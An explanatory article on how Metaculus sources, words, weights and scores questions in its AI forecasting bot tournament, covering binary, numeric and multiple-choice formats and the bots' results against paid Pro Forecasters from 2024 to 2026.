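# How Metaculus sources and designs the questions in its AI forecasting tournament

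## The tournament and its first question plan, July 2024

Metaculus is a forecasting website where people put probabilities on future events and receive scores once the outcomes are known. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions on the platform over twelve years. On July 8, 2024, Metaculus opened a contest on the site for AI programs only. Developers enter bots, which typically collect recent news on a question, pass it to a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) and submit the probability it returns. People can read the questions but cannot answer them in the contest.

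This bot tournament was the first of four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes. Metaculus announced it as a way to measure how the best AI forecasting compares with the best human forecasting on real-world questions. The series began as the AI Forecasting Benchmark. In February 2026, it became part of FutureEval, Metaculus' new home for its AI forecasting work. The value of the comparison depends heavily on which questions Metaculus asks the bots and how it words and scores them.

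The human team consists of ten Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom Metaculus picks for their track record and pays to answer some of the same questions as the bots. The plan for the first season was 100 questions. Metaculus explained in a methodology post that September that it paid the Pros so that each question would get enough human attention. It compares the two teams only on the questions given to both, called paired questions. It uses the bot-only questions to choose the bot team, because choosing from results on the paired questions would tend to favor bots that had got lucky on them.

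Another benchmark is the Community Prediction, a running median of ordinary Metaculus users' forecasts on a question that gives recent forecasts more weight. Metaculus also enters simple bots of its own, the Metac Bots, which cannot win prizes. They share one prompt and differ mainly in the model they use, so differences between their scores are mostly due to the models. The first season had three, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liptay (2024), in *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, reported that the GPT-3.5 bot came last of 55 entrants, with a worse score than it would have earned by answering 50% every time.

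### What a question contains

On September 17, 2024, the bots had to forecast whether the US Department of Agriculture would close a recall of liquid egg products before October 1. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reprints the full question, which has the standard parts.

The title names the company, Michael Foods, along with the product and the deadline. The background quotes the department's notice of June 30: the recall covered about 4,620 pounds of egg product containing milk, an allergen missing from the label. Then come the resolution criteria. The question resolves Yes if the department's web page has changed the recall from "Active" to "Closed" when Metaculus opens the page after September 30, and No if the page still lists it as active. The fine print adds that no other source counts. Strictly speaking, then, the bots were forecasting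 the status line on a government web page. (It did change, and the question resolved Yes.)

Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, a question's background should explain why it matters and give forecasters a starting point. The resolution criteria should leave little room for discretion, and the tedious details go in the fine print. The guidelines also borrow psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant could say definitively if the criteria were met. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails this test because it doesn't define decline. If a question turns out to be ambiguous or impossible to resolve, Metaculus can annul it, canceling it without a score.

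This wording is most of the information a simple bot receives. Metaculus's published Metac Bot prompt has separate slots for the title, background, criteria and fine print, followed by a news summary and the current date.

### How Metaculus scores an answer

All Metaculus scores start from the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. The log score is 0 if that probability was 100% and negative if it was lower. Lu later gave two OpenAI models the egg question and summaries of news from before the question closed. The o3 model's forecast was 80%, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini's was 30%. Since the recall did close, their log scores would be ln(0.80) = −0.22 and ln(0.30) = −1.20.

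The log score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that scores forecasters by the probability they gave the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who thinks a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a six would score better on average by saying 5%. The log score also penalizes false confidence heavily. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't.

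A log score is hard to interpret on its own, because everyone does well on an easy question. So Metaculus ranks the bots by peer score, which is the average difference between one bot's log score and those of all the others on the same question, multiplied by 100. The peer scores on any question add up to zero. The bot tournament uses a spot peer score, which counts only the forecast standing when the question closes, whereas on ordinary questions Metaculus averages scores over the whole time the question is open.

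To compare bots with Pros, Metaculus calculates the peer score as if there were only two participants, the bot team's median forecast and the Pros' median forecast. This is the head-to-head score. For a question that resolves Yes it comes down to

100 × ln(bot forecast / Pro forecast)

Metaculus' *Q4 AI Benchmarking* gives an example of head-to-head scoring from the second season, when the bot "team" was a single bot. The question was whether Donald Trump's net favorability rating would be greater than −4 on December 27, 2024. The bot put the chance at 21% and the Pros at 75%. The answer was Yes, so the bot's score was 100 × ln(0.21 / 0.75) = −127.3. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate. When a question resolves No, the formula uses the probabilities of No. For example, the bot gave a 20% chance that a tracker of dairy recalls would show more than one recall for December 2024,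 and the Pros gave 62%. The tracker did not show more than one, so the bot earned 100 × ln(0.80 / 0.38) = +74.4.

Averages over a season are much smaller than this. Liptay illustrates a score of about −11 with questions that really are 50–50. A forecaster who answers 28% or 72% at random would average about that score against one who always answers 50%. That is a substantial difference in skill, but a forecaster can lose ten times as many points on a single unlucky question.

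### The plan for the first quarter

This is why Metaculus planned 250 to 500 questions for the quarter. Each day at 10:30 a.m. US Eastern time, 5 to 10 new binary questions would open for 24 hours. Binary questions resolve Yes or No and take one probability as an answer. Even on this scale, chance could affect the results considerably. In September 2024, with the equivalent of 47 independent paired questions scored, the 95% confidence interval for one Metac Bot against the Pros ran from −14 to 28.

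The one-day window suits software, which can be scheduled to run every morning. It also makes the bots easier to compare, since they all work from roughly the same day's news. The official rules on the tournament page kept people out of the forecasting process. Bots had to submit through the site's programming interface and publish their reasoning with each forecast. A developer could improve a bot during the season, but could not adjust it after looking at its answers to open questions.

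The Pros had more time than the bots. According to the September post, humans typically had one to three days per question, and Metaculus used the forecast as it stood when the Community Prediction became public. The Pros may therefore have seen a day or two more news than the bots on some questions. This probably mattered little on a question with a month to run, but it could matter a good deal if something relevant happened on the second day.

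### Where the questions came from

Metaculus copied some of the bots' questions from the Quarterly Cup, a contest on the same site in which humans make quick forecasts on topical questions. The Cup adds a few questions each week, and all of them resolve by the end of the quarter, which matches the bot tournament's calendar. But Metaculus' *Quarterly Cup* (2024) lists only 62 questions for that quarter, one-fourth of the minimum the bots needed.

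The main Metaculus feed is much larger. Users propose questions on almost any subject, and volunteer moderators review them. Many run far too long for the tournament, and forecasts ten or more years ahead are one of the site's specialties. Metaculus could copy new questions that were due to resolve within the quarter. It also modified existing questions with later deadlines so that they would resolve in time. For instance, one question on the site in 2024 was which of 15 countries would confirm infections with a particular type of mpox before January 1, 2025. To use a question like that in the summer season, a writer would have to change the deadline to the end of September.

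Other questions were about numbers that anyone can look up. The launch announcement mentions FRED, the economic database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Such questions are attractive partly because they are quick to resolve. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and even at 15 minutes each, 300 questions would take nearly two working weeks. One question that Lu reprints was whether Tesla shares would close at $230 or more on September 30, according to Yahoo Finance. The answer would be easy to check but hard to predict, because the shares had closed at $230.29, just above the threshold, a few days before the question opened.

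Finally, Metaculus wrote questions specifically for the bots. The September post lists these as a separate category, though it probably overlaps with the economic series. Writing new questions let Metaculus choose the deadline and the source, and made it less likely that someone had already published a forecast on the same thing.

### Leaks and copying

Researchers often test language models on past questions because they can score the forecasts immediately. But the model's training data may contain the answers, or a search tool may return an article written or edited after the event. Metaculus avoids this by using live questions. On September 17, for example, no document could record what the egg recall page would show on October 1. Each season also has new questions, so developers cannot train a bot on a fixed test.

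It is hard to say how much difference this makes. Lu tested models retrospectively on 334 questions from the first season, using news filtered by publication date, and on 130 later questions, using news collected on the day each question opened. The o3 model's Brier score, a measure of squared error where lower is better, was 0.1352 on the first set and 0.1375 on the second. Leakage seems to have been slight in that case, but the comparison is inconclusive because the sets contain different questions.

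Live questions don't stop bots from copying public forecasts. The tournament rules allowed bots to use forecasts from other platforms or from Metaculus itself, because human forecasters can use them too. Metaculus therefore had to address copying through how it ran the questions. It hid the Community Prediction while the bots were forecasting, released the bots' copies of Quarterly Cup questions before the Cup's own Community Prediction became visible, and had the Pros work in a private project.

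Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark*, a post on the winners of the second season, reports that the Community Prediction would have come second among the bots. A bot that could see and copy it would have beaten nearly every other bot without any forecasting ability.

Market prices create the same difficulty. ForecastBench, a rival test from the Forecasting Research Institute, does take some of its questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to Epoch AI. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts on those market questions, found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price. After correction for the number of tests, none scored significantly better. Most entrants would have scored better by copying the price, so it is hard to treat a good score on such questions as evidence of reasoning.

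Metaculus therefore tried to minimize questions with an easily found counterpart on its own site, on other prediction sites or in financial markets. The Tesla question is an obvious exception, since Tesla option prices imply a probability for much the same event. Of the 13 winning bot makers who answered a survey after the second season, three said their bots specifically looked for related forecasts on Metaculus or prediction markets.

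### What the selection costs

Events that many people care about tend to attract prediction markets, so a rule against questions with obvious counterparts there pushes the tournament toward less familiar ones. Its questions are therefore not a random sample of what people want forecast. The schedule had a similar effect, because the first season ran during a US presidential campaign but ended before the vote. Metaculus could not ask who would win, so it asked about the candidates' net favorability ratings on September 1 and October 1, and forecasting a poll average is different from forecasting an election. Politics was still the largest category in Lu's set, with 112 of the 334 questions, followed by economics and finance with 82.

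Time horizons are also short, averaging 38 days between forecast and resolution according to Lu. In its September post, Metaculus left open whether skill on one-year questions carries over to much longer ones. Staff need a public source they can check quickly, which favors published figures over developments that take judgment to assess. Metaculus now says its writers largely avoid the entertainment questions common on prediction markets and prefer events of global importance.

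None of this obviously favors either team, since bots and Pros answer the same paired questions, but it does limit how well the score generalizes. The tournament mostly measures how well each side forecasts questions that resolve within weeks and have no good market price to look up. In everyday use, a bot or a person could look up a price whenever one existed. The gap between bots and Pros could be quite different on another mix of questions.

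## Yes/no questions only: the two seasons of 2024

Every question in the first two seasons of the bot tournament was yes/no. On its main site, Metaculus lets people forecast a number, such as next year's economic growth, by giving a probability distribution over a range of values. In the tournament, it replaced a numeric question like "What will US GDP be?" with a series of threshold questions, such as "Will US GDP be >2%?" and "Will US GDP be >4%?"

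Metaculus asked only yes/no questions because submitting a distribution through the site's programming interface was complicated at the time, and it wanted to test bots' reasoning about the future rather than their handling of an interface. It hoped to have a simpler interface and numeric questions by the fourth quarter, but numeric questions only arrived in January 2025. Metaculus also split many multiple-choice questions into yes/no questions, one for each option.

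Threshold questions are simple to answer, but they can turn a small disagreement about a number into a large disagreement about a probability. One question in the second season was whether home prices in Virginia Beach would be at least 4.0% higher in November 2024 than a year earlier, according to the property site Zillow. The top bot's forecast was 20% and the Pros' was 75%. Two forecasters would differ by about as much if they expected increases of 3.6% and 4.3%, each with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The first should put the chance of reaching 4.0% at about 21%, and the second at about 73%.

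The question resolved Yes, so the bot's head-to-head score was −132. If Zillow had reported 3.9%, the score would have been +116. With a numeric question, the score would have depended much less on which side of 4.0% the figure fell on.

### Weights for related questions

Asking about several thresholds recovers some of the lost detail, but the answers are not independent. If growth is 5%, both GDP questions resolve Yes, and a forecaster who underestimated growth loses points twice for one mistake. Treating the two questions as independent evidence would make the results look more certain than they are.

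Metaculus deals with this by giving each question a weight between 0 and 1. The weight multiplies the score and also determines how much of a question it counts as in the statistical tests. In the extreme case of 100 identical questions, each would get a weight of 1/100. Real groups are less redundant than that. For a group of N logically related questions, Metaculus proposed giving each one

weight = log2(N + 1) / (N + 1)

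In a group of three questions, each gets a weight of log2(4) / 4 = 0.5, so the group counts for 1.5. The largest group in the first season had six questions, which get 0.40 each and together count for about 2.4. A group of 64, such as one question for each team in the March Madness college basketball championship, would count for about 5.9. The formula only makes sense for groups, because it would give a single question (N = 1) a weight of 0.5, whereas Metaculus gives an independent question a weight of 1.

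One way to understand the formula is that N thresholds divide a range into N + 1 intervals. If the intervals are equally likely, it takes log2(N + 1) yes/no answers to find out which one contains the number. Three thresholds therefore provide at most as much information as two yes/no answers, and the formula counts them as slightly less than that. Real correlations vary, and Metaculus acknowledges that the right weight is often subjective and that reasonable people could disagree about it.

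When Metaculus repeats a question, it gives the first version a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. It does this partly because the outcomes are correlated, and partly because the earlier forecasts are public by then and a bot could copy them. For questions that were only similar, Metaculus used its judgment, for example by reducing the weights of those on Donald Trump's and Kamala Harris's net favorability ratings.

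By late September 2024, about 60% of the first season's questions had weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and the rest had a weight of 1. At that rate, 100 questions count as roughly 70 independent ones. All else equal, that makes the confidence intervals about a fifth wider.

Weighting the questions also moved some bots a long way on the leaderboard. The Metac Bot running on GPT-4o rose from 13th to 6th, partly because three questions about geomagnetic storms, on each of which it had scored below −25, now counted as 1.5 questions in total. RyansAGI, a bot by Metaculus employee Ryan Beck, fell from 18th to 36th even though it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took these moves as a sign of how much luck remained in the rankings at that point.

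Metaculus worked out these weights partway through the first season, and the site's leaderboard did not use them. For the second season, it planned to set each question's weight at launch so that the weights would count toward the prizes. Setting them at launch also removes any suspicion that someone chose the weights after seeing who would benefit.

### Consistency

Logical consistency was one of the things that christian and Aldred (2024), in *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, said the contests would measure, and groups of related questions made this possible. Liptay gives an example from the first season about the total market value of all cryptocurrencies on September 29, 2024:

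- A: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion?
- B: Will it be more than $2 trillion?
- C: Will it be more than $1.5 trillion but no more than $2 trillion?

If A is true, then exactly one of B and C is true, so the probabilities of B and C should add up to the probability of A. On average, the sum was 1.02 times the probability of A for the Pros' median forecasts and 1.24 times for the bot team. So if the bot team gave A a 50% chance, it would typically give B and C a total of 62%. Most individual bots did considerably worse. Each Pro's own forecasts were consistent, but medians of consistent forecasts don't have to add up exactly, so the small discrepancy in the Pros' median is unsurprising.

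Liptay describes the bots' problem as scope neglect, a failure to take proper account of size or range. It may also arise because a simple bot sends each question to the model separately, without the model's answers to the others. The same problem occurred with the split multiple-choice questions, where Metaculus found that the bots' probabilities often added up to more than 150%.

This is a real weakness, but the yes/no format let it hurt scores more. A multiple-choice question forces the probabilities to sum to 100%, and on a numeric question a forecaster can't give a value above $2 trillion a higher chance than a value above $1.5 trillion. Some of the Pros' lead in 2024 may therefore have come from bot mistakes that another format would have prevented.

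Phil Godzin, a software engineer, found a way around the problem with pgodzinai, the bot that won the second season. He spent between 15 and 40 hours on the bot, which won $9,658 of the $30,000 in prizes, more than twice as much as the runner-up. Godzin suspected that much of its success came from its first step, in which a language model grouped related questions so that the bot could forecast them in batches. The bot could then check that the probabilities for a set of options added up to 100%, or that the chance of President Biden signing more than four executive orders was no higher than the chance of more than three.

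It's hard to know how much this helped, because the bot also drew on two news services and combined eight forecasts per question from two models, dropping the two most extreme and averaging the rest. Godzin told Metaculus that the advantage might disappear in the next season, because the new numeric and multiple-choice questions would enforce consistency for everyone.

The bot did lose first place that season. Wilson and Bash (2025) recalculated the leaderboard in *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* using only binary questions, and the result looked much more like the previous leaderboard. That fits Godzin's expectation, but batching can't have been the only reason the bot did well, because it still came 7th out of 173 in spring 2026 with all the question types in use, according to Metaculus.

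### Questions that resolve early

Yes/no questions with a deadline also distort the standings while a season is still running. A question like "Will X happen before October 1?" can resolve Yes as soon as X happens, but it can't resolve No until the deadline, so nearly all the questions that resolve early resolve Yes.

Metaculus illustrates this with an imaginary ten-year tournament. It has 100 questions of the form "Will X occur before 2034?", and each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the decade. A perfect forecaster answers 20% on every question, and an overly optimistic one answers 50%. After a year, about two of the events have happened. The optimist's log score on each is ln(0.5) = −0.69, while the perfect forecaster's is ln(0.2) = −1.61, so the optimist leads and stays ahead for the next nine years. Then the other 80 or so questions resolve No, and the perfect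 forecaster finishes with a total of about −50, well ahead of the optimist's −69.

The remedy is to leave each question off the leaderboard until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is already known. Metaculus did this in its September analysis, but the leaderboard on the site still included questions that had resolved early.

This mattered more for bots than it would have for the Pros. In the first season, the bot team tended to overestimate how likely events were. When it forecast around 29%, the events happened only 12% of the time. A leaderboard with too many Yes answers would have rewarded that mistake, and developers might have been looking at it while deciding how to change their bots. The final results did not have this problem because they included the No answers.

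### Results of the two seasons

| | First season (Q3 2024) | Second season (Q4 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Bots | 55 | 44 |
| Questions | more than 300 (255 weighted) | 402 |
| Paired questions, weighted | 113 | 96 |
| Size of bot team | 9 | 1 |
| Head-to-head score | −11.3 | −8.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | −21.8 to −0.7 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Bot team's baseline score | 62 | 29 |

The Pros were more accurate in both seasons, but the difference was statistically significant only in the first. Of the 402 questions in the second season, 280 were bot-only and 122 also went to the Pros. When Metaculus tested the median forecasts of teams of top bots on the bot-only questions, no team did better than pgodzinai alone.

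Metaculus published the second season's results under the title "Bots Are Closing The Gap". Readers pointed out that the title was hard to justify, since a result that isn't significant doesn't mean the two sides are about equal. Metaculus agreed that it was "a bit dramatic". The improvement of 2.4 points was far too small to distinguish from chance, and a constant gap of 10 points would fit the results of both seasons well.

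Such a difference can easily arise from a single question. pgodzinai gave a 3% chance that Nvidia would have the world's largest market value at the end of 2024, while the Pros gave 72%. The bot's comments put Nvidia's value at $1.2 trillion, when it was about $3.6 trillion. But Nvidia didn't finish the year on top, so the bot gained 124 points. If that question had full weight, the bot's average without it would have been about −10.3, and more than half of the improvement would disappear.

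By another measure, the gap between the Pros and the bot team did not narrow. In the first season, the Pros' average forecast was 36 percentage points higher on questions that resolved Yes than on those that resolved No, compared with 21 points for the bot team. In the second season, the figures were 44 and 26. The bot team's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities matched the frequency of events, did improve. It no longer tended to overestimate, as it had in the first season, but the "team" was now a single bot, so the comparison is not like for like.

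### Harder questions in the second season

The largest change between the seasons was the drop in the bot team's baseline score from 62 to 29. This score compares a forecast with chance instead of with other forecasters. On a yes/no question, a forecast of 50% scores 0 and complete certainty in the right answer scores 100.

Metaculus attributes the large fall in the bots' scores to the questions, because it had deliberately asked more whose outcomes seemed uncertain. Even a perfect forecaster scores badly on those. If the true probability of every event is 50%, the best possible average baseline score is 0. If every question has one outcome with a 93% chance, a perfect forecaster averages about 63, and if that chance is 80%, about 28. So a moderate increase in uncertainty is enough to explain a drop of this size.

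The change in team size can't explain it. Metaculus calculated the baseline score for teams of one to ten bots in the second season, and they all scored between 25 and 29.

There is also some evidence that the field was getting stronger. The GPT-4o Metac Bot kept the same prompt in both seasons, and Metaculus gave it what Metaculus thought was a better news source for the second, but Wilson and Bash report that it fell from 4th place to 17th. Metaculus's new bot, which ran on OpenAI's later o1-preview model, came 6th. Rankings depend on who enters, and some of the weaker developers may have dropped out after the first season, but these results are still hard to reconcile with a halving of the bots' skill.

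Peer and head-to-head scores are much less sensitive to difficulty because both sides face the same uncertainty, but difficulty still affects them. On an easy question, both teams may forecast 97%, which gives a difference of zero, so a season with many easy questions will pull the average gap toward zero. Harder questions leave more room for one team to know something the other doesn't, unless the outcome is so random that neither can know much.

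Metaculus also gave the Pros slightly harder questions than the ones it kept for the bots alone. This makes good use of expensive human forecasters, since paying ten people to forecast something that almost certainly won't happen adds little information. But Metaculus therefore picked its bot team on somewhat easier questions than those it used to compare the team with the Pros. A bot that avoided mistakes on easy questions could make the team ahead of one that was better at hard ones, and the head-to-head score would then understate what the best bots could do.

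## Numeric and multiple-choice questions from January 2025

On January 20, 2025, Metaculus opened the third season of the bot tournament, the first to include numeric and multiple-choice questions alongside binary ones. A numeric question asks for a quantity, such as the average US price of gasoline in April 2026. A multiple-choice question lists mutually exclusive options. One asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, with four options from "warmest" to "outside top 10".

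Wilson and Bash counted 424 questions in the first quarter of 2025, of which Metaculus annulled 15. About 57% were binary, 21% numeric and 22% multiple-choice. The second quarter had 348 scored questions in almost the same proportions (58%, 21% and 21%).

### Shorter windows

Metaculus also changed the timetable. In 2024, questions opened every morning and stayed open for 24 hours. In the first quarter of 2025, ten questions opened together at a random hour each weekday and closed at the end of that hour. In the second quarter, Metaculus opened questions one at a time, every two hours, day and night. Each stayed open for two hours, and there were about 50 a week.

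Metaculus said the random timing was meant to reinforce the principle of "no human in the loop". The 2024 rules let developers start their bots by hand each day. With a 24-hour window, developers could easily have broken the ban on adjusting a bot after seeing its answers, and this would have been hard to detect. A one-hour window at an unpredictable time makes such cheating much less practical. By the second quarter, 50 two-hour windows took up about 100 of the 168 hours in a week, so anyone trying to cheat throughout would have had to work at night as well. A determined team could still have interfered with some questions, but would have struggled to do so for a whole season.

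The drawback is that scores depend more on a bot's reliability. An hour's outage in 2024 would usually only have delayed a forecast, but in early 2025 it could make a bot miss ten questions. Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores and gives zero for a missed question, so a bot that forecasts well but often fails to run will finish low. One developer reported that technical glitches had kept a bot from answering many questions in the first quarter. The Pros had two days for each question, so a brief outage would not have made them miss one.

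### What a bot submits

For a multiple-choice question, a bot sends a probability for each option instead of a single one, and these must add up to 100%.

For a numeric question, the bot has to send a cumulative distribution, a list of 201 probabilities. Each is the chance that the answer will be at or below a given point in the question's range. The 201 points divide the range into 200 bins, and the probability of a bin is the difference between the probabilities at its two ends. Suppose the gasoline question had a range of $3 to $5, so that each bin was one cent wide. If a bot gave a 52% chance of a price up to $4.10 and a 55% chance of a price up to $4.11, it would be giving the bin between them a 3% chance.

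Bots don't need a language model to write out all 201 numbers. The documentation for Metaculus's programming interface suggests choosing a few percentiles, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th, and letting software fill in the rest. The result must still meet several conditions:

- Each value must be at least 0.00005 higher than the one before, so no bin can have a probability of zero.
- If a bound is closed, all the probability on that side must lie inside the range. If it is open, the bot must leave at least 0.1% beyond it.
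- No bin can have more than a set maximum probability.

The maximum was 59% during 2025. Metaculus' December 2025 post *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting* announced a reduction to 20% for the following season. The change gave bots the same limit as people who entered forecasts on the website. Metaculus expected it to affect only a small minority of forecasts.

### How numeric answers are scored

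The log score for a numeric question uses probability density instead of probability. On Metaculus's scale, a flat forecast, which puts 0.5% in each of the 200 bins, has a density of 1 everywhere, so a bin with 3% has a density of 6. The minimum step of 0.00005 corresponds to a density of 0.01, which keeps a forecaster's score from becoming infinitely bad.

Metaculus also appears to halve numeric peer scores. It gives the best possible peer score as 691 on a binary question and 408 on a continuous one. The first figure is 100 × ln(0.999 / 0.001), from the highest and lowest probabilities the site accepts. The same calculation with the highest and lowest densities, about 35 and 0.01, gives 816, or twice the stated maximum. An older version of Metaculus's scoring page explicitly divides the numeric baseline score by two, a factor chosen so that numeric and binary questions would have similar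 averages. The head-to-head score for a numeric question should therefore be

100 × ln(bot density / Pro density) / 2

This format greatly reduces the problem with thresholds. On the question about Virginia Beach home prices, the bot's score differed by about 250 points depending on whether the increase was just above or just below the 4.0% threshold. If the two sides had submitted distributions centered on 3.6% and 4.3%, with the same half-point standard deviation as before, the bot would have scored about −7 for an increase of 4.0% and +7 for one of 3.9%.

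The limit on each bin mattered because, under this formula, a bot with 59% in the correct bin would have outscored an equally confident person limited to 20% by 54 points (100 × ln(0.59 / 0.20) / 2).

### Mistakes in handling the formats

With the new formats, bots could lose points for reasons that had little to do with forecasting skill. In the second quarter, Metaculus found a bug in the code that many competitors and its own Metac Bots used to read multiple-choice answers. It relaunched the eight affected questions.

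The developers made mistakes too. One reported that their bot's biggest loss came from getting "millions" wrong on a numeric question. Another said that about 30% of individual runs on numeric and multiple-choice questions failed, compared with 3% on binary questions. The usual cause was that the bot gave a lower value for a higher percentile. A bot can still forecast a question after a failed run, because it can run several times and combine the forecasts that work.

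In the first quarter, one team's bot gave too little probability to answers beyond open bounds, which the team said "cost us a lot". When the answer falls outside the range, Metaculus scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question about whether that would happen. If one bot gave this outcome the minimum of 0.1% and a rival gave it 5%, the first bot would trail by about 200 points, even after Metaculus halves the scores.

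Metaculus rejects any numeric forecast that puts little or no probability inside the question's range. The Metac Bots, especially those running weaker models, were prone to making such forecasts in the second quarter because their prompt didn't mention the bounds. The rejections mean that bots aren't penalized for their worst numeric answers, though Metaculus points out that its website doesn't let people submit such forecasts either.

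This probably had little effect on the comparison with the Pros. For numeric questions, Metaculus averages the distributions of the ten bots on the team. If one bot put no probability near the correct answer, the team's density there would be at most 10% lower, which would lower its score on that question by about 5 points.

### Spiked forecasts

Bots could also gain points unfairly on numeric questions that can only have whole-number answers. The standard format still divides the range into 200 bins, so a bot can put nearly all its probability in the bins that contain whole numbers and almost none in the rest. Metaculus calls the resulting spiky graph a "porcupine distribution". A program can produce one easily, while a person has to enter a forecast by clicking on a screen.

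Consider a question with 41 possible answers, from 0 to 40. Suppose a bot and a Pro both think there is a 10% chance that the answer will be 17, and it is. The Pro draws a smooth curve, which spreads this 10% over about five bins (200 / 41 = 4.9). The density at 17 is about 4.1. The bot puts the whole 10% in a single bin, for a density of 20. Its head-to-head score is

100 × ln(20 / 4.1) / 2 = +79

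even though the two had exactly the same opinion. In a sense, the bot's forecast really is better, because it gives almost no probability to impossible answers such as 17.4. But the Pro knows just as well that those are impossible, and simply has no convenient way to enter it.

A team gains less if only some of its bots use spikes. If one bot in ten used them and the others had the Pro's smooth curve, the team would gain about 16 points. The 20% limit on each bin doesn't prevent this, since the spike in this example has only 10%, but it does reduce the advantage when a bot is very confident. If a bot gives the correct number a 40% chance, the limit cuts the advantage from 79 points to 45.

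Metaculus's solution is to convert these questions to discrete ones, which have one bin for each possible answer. Everyone's forecast then has the same resolution, and there are no gaps between the spikes to exploit. Metaculus intends discrete questions for cases with 200 or fewer possible outcomes. Its example is a question about how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, which had 152 possible outcomes (0 to 150, plus "more than 150"). Spikes would have been worth much less there, about 14 points, because most of the bins already contained a whole number.

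The conversion depends on staff noticing the problem. Many of the converted questions came from the main site, where they had started out as continuous. Bot makers know about spikes. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 season, says the bot builds its numeric and discrete forecasts from "percentiles and spikes". That is reasonable on a discrete question, and it doesn't show that the bot gained an unfair advantage.

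### Results by format

The table shows the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros, with the number of paired questions in parentheses.

| | Binary | Multiple-choice | Numeric | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | −9.8 (48) | −37.5 (24) | −8.7 (20) | −17.7 (96) |
| Q2 2025 | −14.8 (55) | −32.9 (17) | −23.2 (21) | −20.0 (93) |
| Spring 2026 | −2.5 (63) | −5.0 (9) | +3.5 (21) | −1.3 (99) |

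The Pros were significantly more accurate in both 2025 seasons, with 95% confidence intervals of −28.3 to −7.0 in the first quarter and −28.6 to −11.4 in the second. The figures by format leave out four paired questions from the first quarter and six numeric ones from spring 2026, which were probably discrete.

In the first quarter, Metaculus picked the paired questions by hand to cover diverse themes and avoid related outcomes. In the second quarter, it mostly drew them at random from each week's bot questions. Random selection removes a weakness of the 2024 design, in which the Pros got slightly harder questions than the ones Metaculus used to choose the bot team.

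The bots seem to have been weakest on multiple-choice questions in 2025. Over the two seasons, the bot team averaged −35.6 on 41 multiple-choice questions and −13.5 on the 144 other questions. If scores vary about as much within each format as they do overall, that difference is roughly two and a half standard errors, so it is probably not just luck. This is surprising because the format forces the bots' probabilities to sum to 100%, which should have helped them.

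But scores in different formats are not on the same scale. A question with more options generally leaves more room for disagreement about the right one. Metaculus adjusts the baseline score for this by dividing it by the logarithm of the number of options, but it doesn't adjust the peer score. If every multiple-choice question in the second quarter had offered four options, the same adjustment would have halved the bots' multiple-choice peer score relative to their binary one, from −32.9 to about −16, which is close to their binary score of −14.8.

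Numeric scores have the opposite problem if Metaculus halves them. The second quarter's score of −23.2 would then mean that the bot team typically gave the correct answer 63% as much probability density as the Pros did. The bots typically gave the correct answer 72% as much probability as the Pros did on multiple-choice questions and 86% as much on binary questions. By this measure, numeric questions were the bots' worst format that quarter, although their numeric figure had been much better in the first quarter, at 84%.

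The bots' small lead on numeric questions in spring 2026 is very fragile, because a 79-point gain on one of 21 questions would raise the average by 3.8 points, more than the whole lead. Metaculus advises against putting much weight on the results by question format.

### Did the new formats widen the Pros' lead?

The bots' overall score fell from −8.9 in the last quarter of 2024 to −17.7 in the first quarter of 2025 and −20.0 in the second. Metaculus suggests that the addition of numeric and multiple-choice questions may partly explain the decline, since the Pros' lead over the bots tends to be larger on them.

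In the first quarter of 2025, the bots scored −9.8 on binary questions alone, almost the same as before, so the new formats account for about nine-tenths of the fall. That share comes entirely from multiple-choice questions, because the bots did slightly better on numeric questions than on binary ones. In the second quarter, the bots scored −14.8 on binary questions, so the new formats explain only about half of the 11-point fall since 2024, and the rest also appears in the binary scores.

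The first quarter's rankings also suggest that question format affected the results. Across all 96 paired questions, every individual Pro outscored every bot. On the binary questions alone, one of the Metac Bots would have ranked sixth among the Pros and bots combined. Metaculus' *Announcing the Winners of the Q1 2025 AI Forecasting Benchmark Tournament* (2025) reports that the Metac Bot running on OpenAI's o1 model came first among the bots overall but only fifth on binary questions. Metaculus inferred that competitors had found the new formats difficult. The winning Metac Bot may have gained as much from code that handled the new formats correctly as from good judgment.

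Still, the two years aren't directly comparable. Many of the binary questions in 2024 were numeric or multiple-choice questions reworded as binary ones, and in 2025 Metaculus could ask such questions directly. The bot team also grew from one member to ten. Metaculus chose the ten based on their performance across all three formats, so they weren't necessarily its best team for binary questions.

Metaculus's other explanation is that the Pros improved. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments, and by 2025 they had practiced as a team for several months. When Metaculus asked them, they said that learning to work together and borrowing each other's methods had helped more than new AI tools.

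Some indirect evidence supports this. The Metac Bot running on GPT-4o fell from 17th of 44 at the end of 2024 to 44th of 45 and then 82nd of 96. Its prompt hardly changed, so the other bots were probably getting better. If they were, and the gap on binary questions still didn't shrink, either the Pros must have improved too or the questions must have suited the Pros better. But rank is a poor measure of progress, partly because late entrants start in the middle of the leaderboard with zero points and push down any bot with a negative score. Another Metac Bot, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved erratically, from 42nd of 44 to 34th of 45 to 54th of 96.

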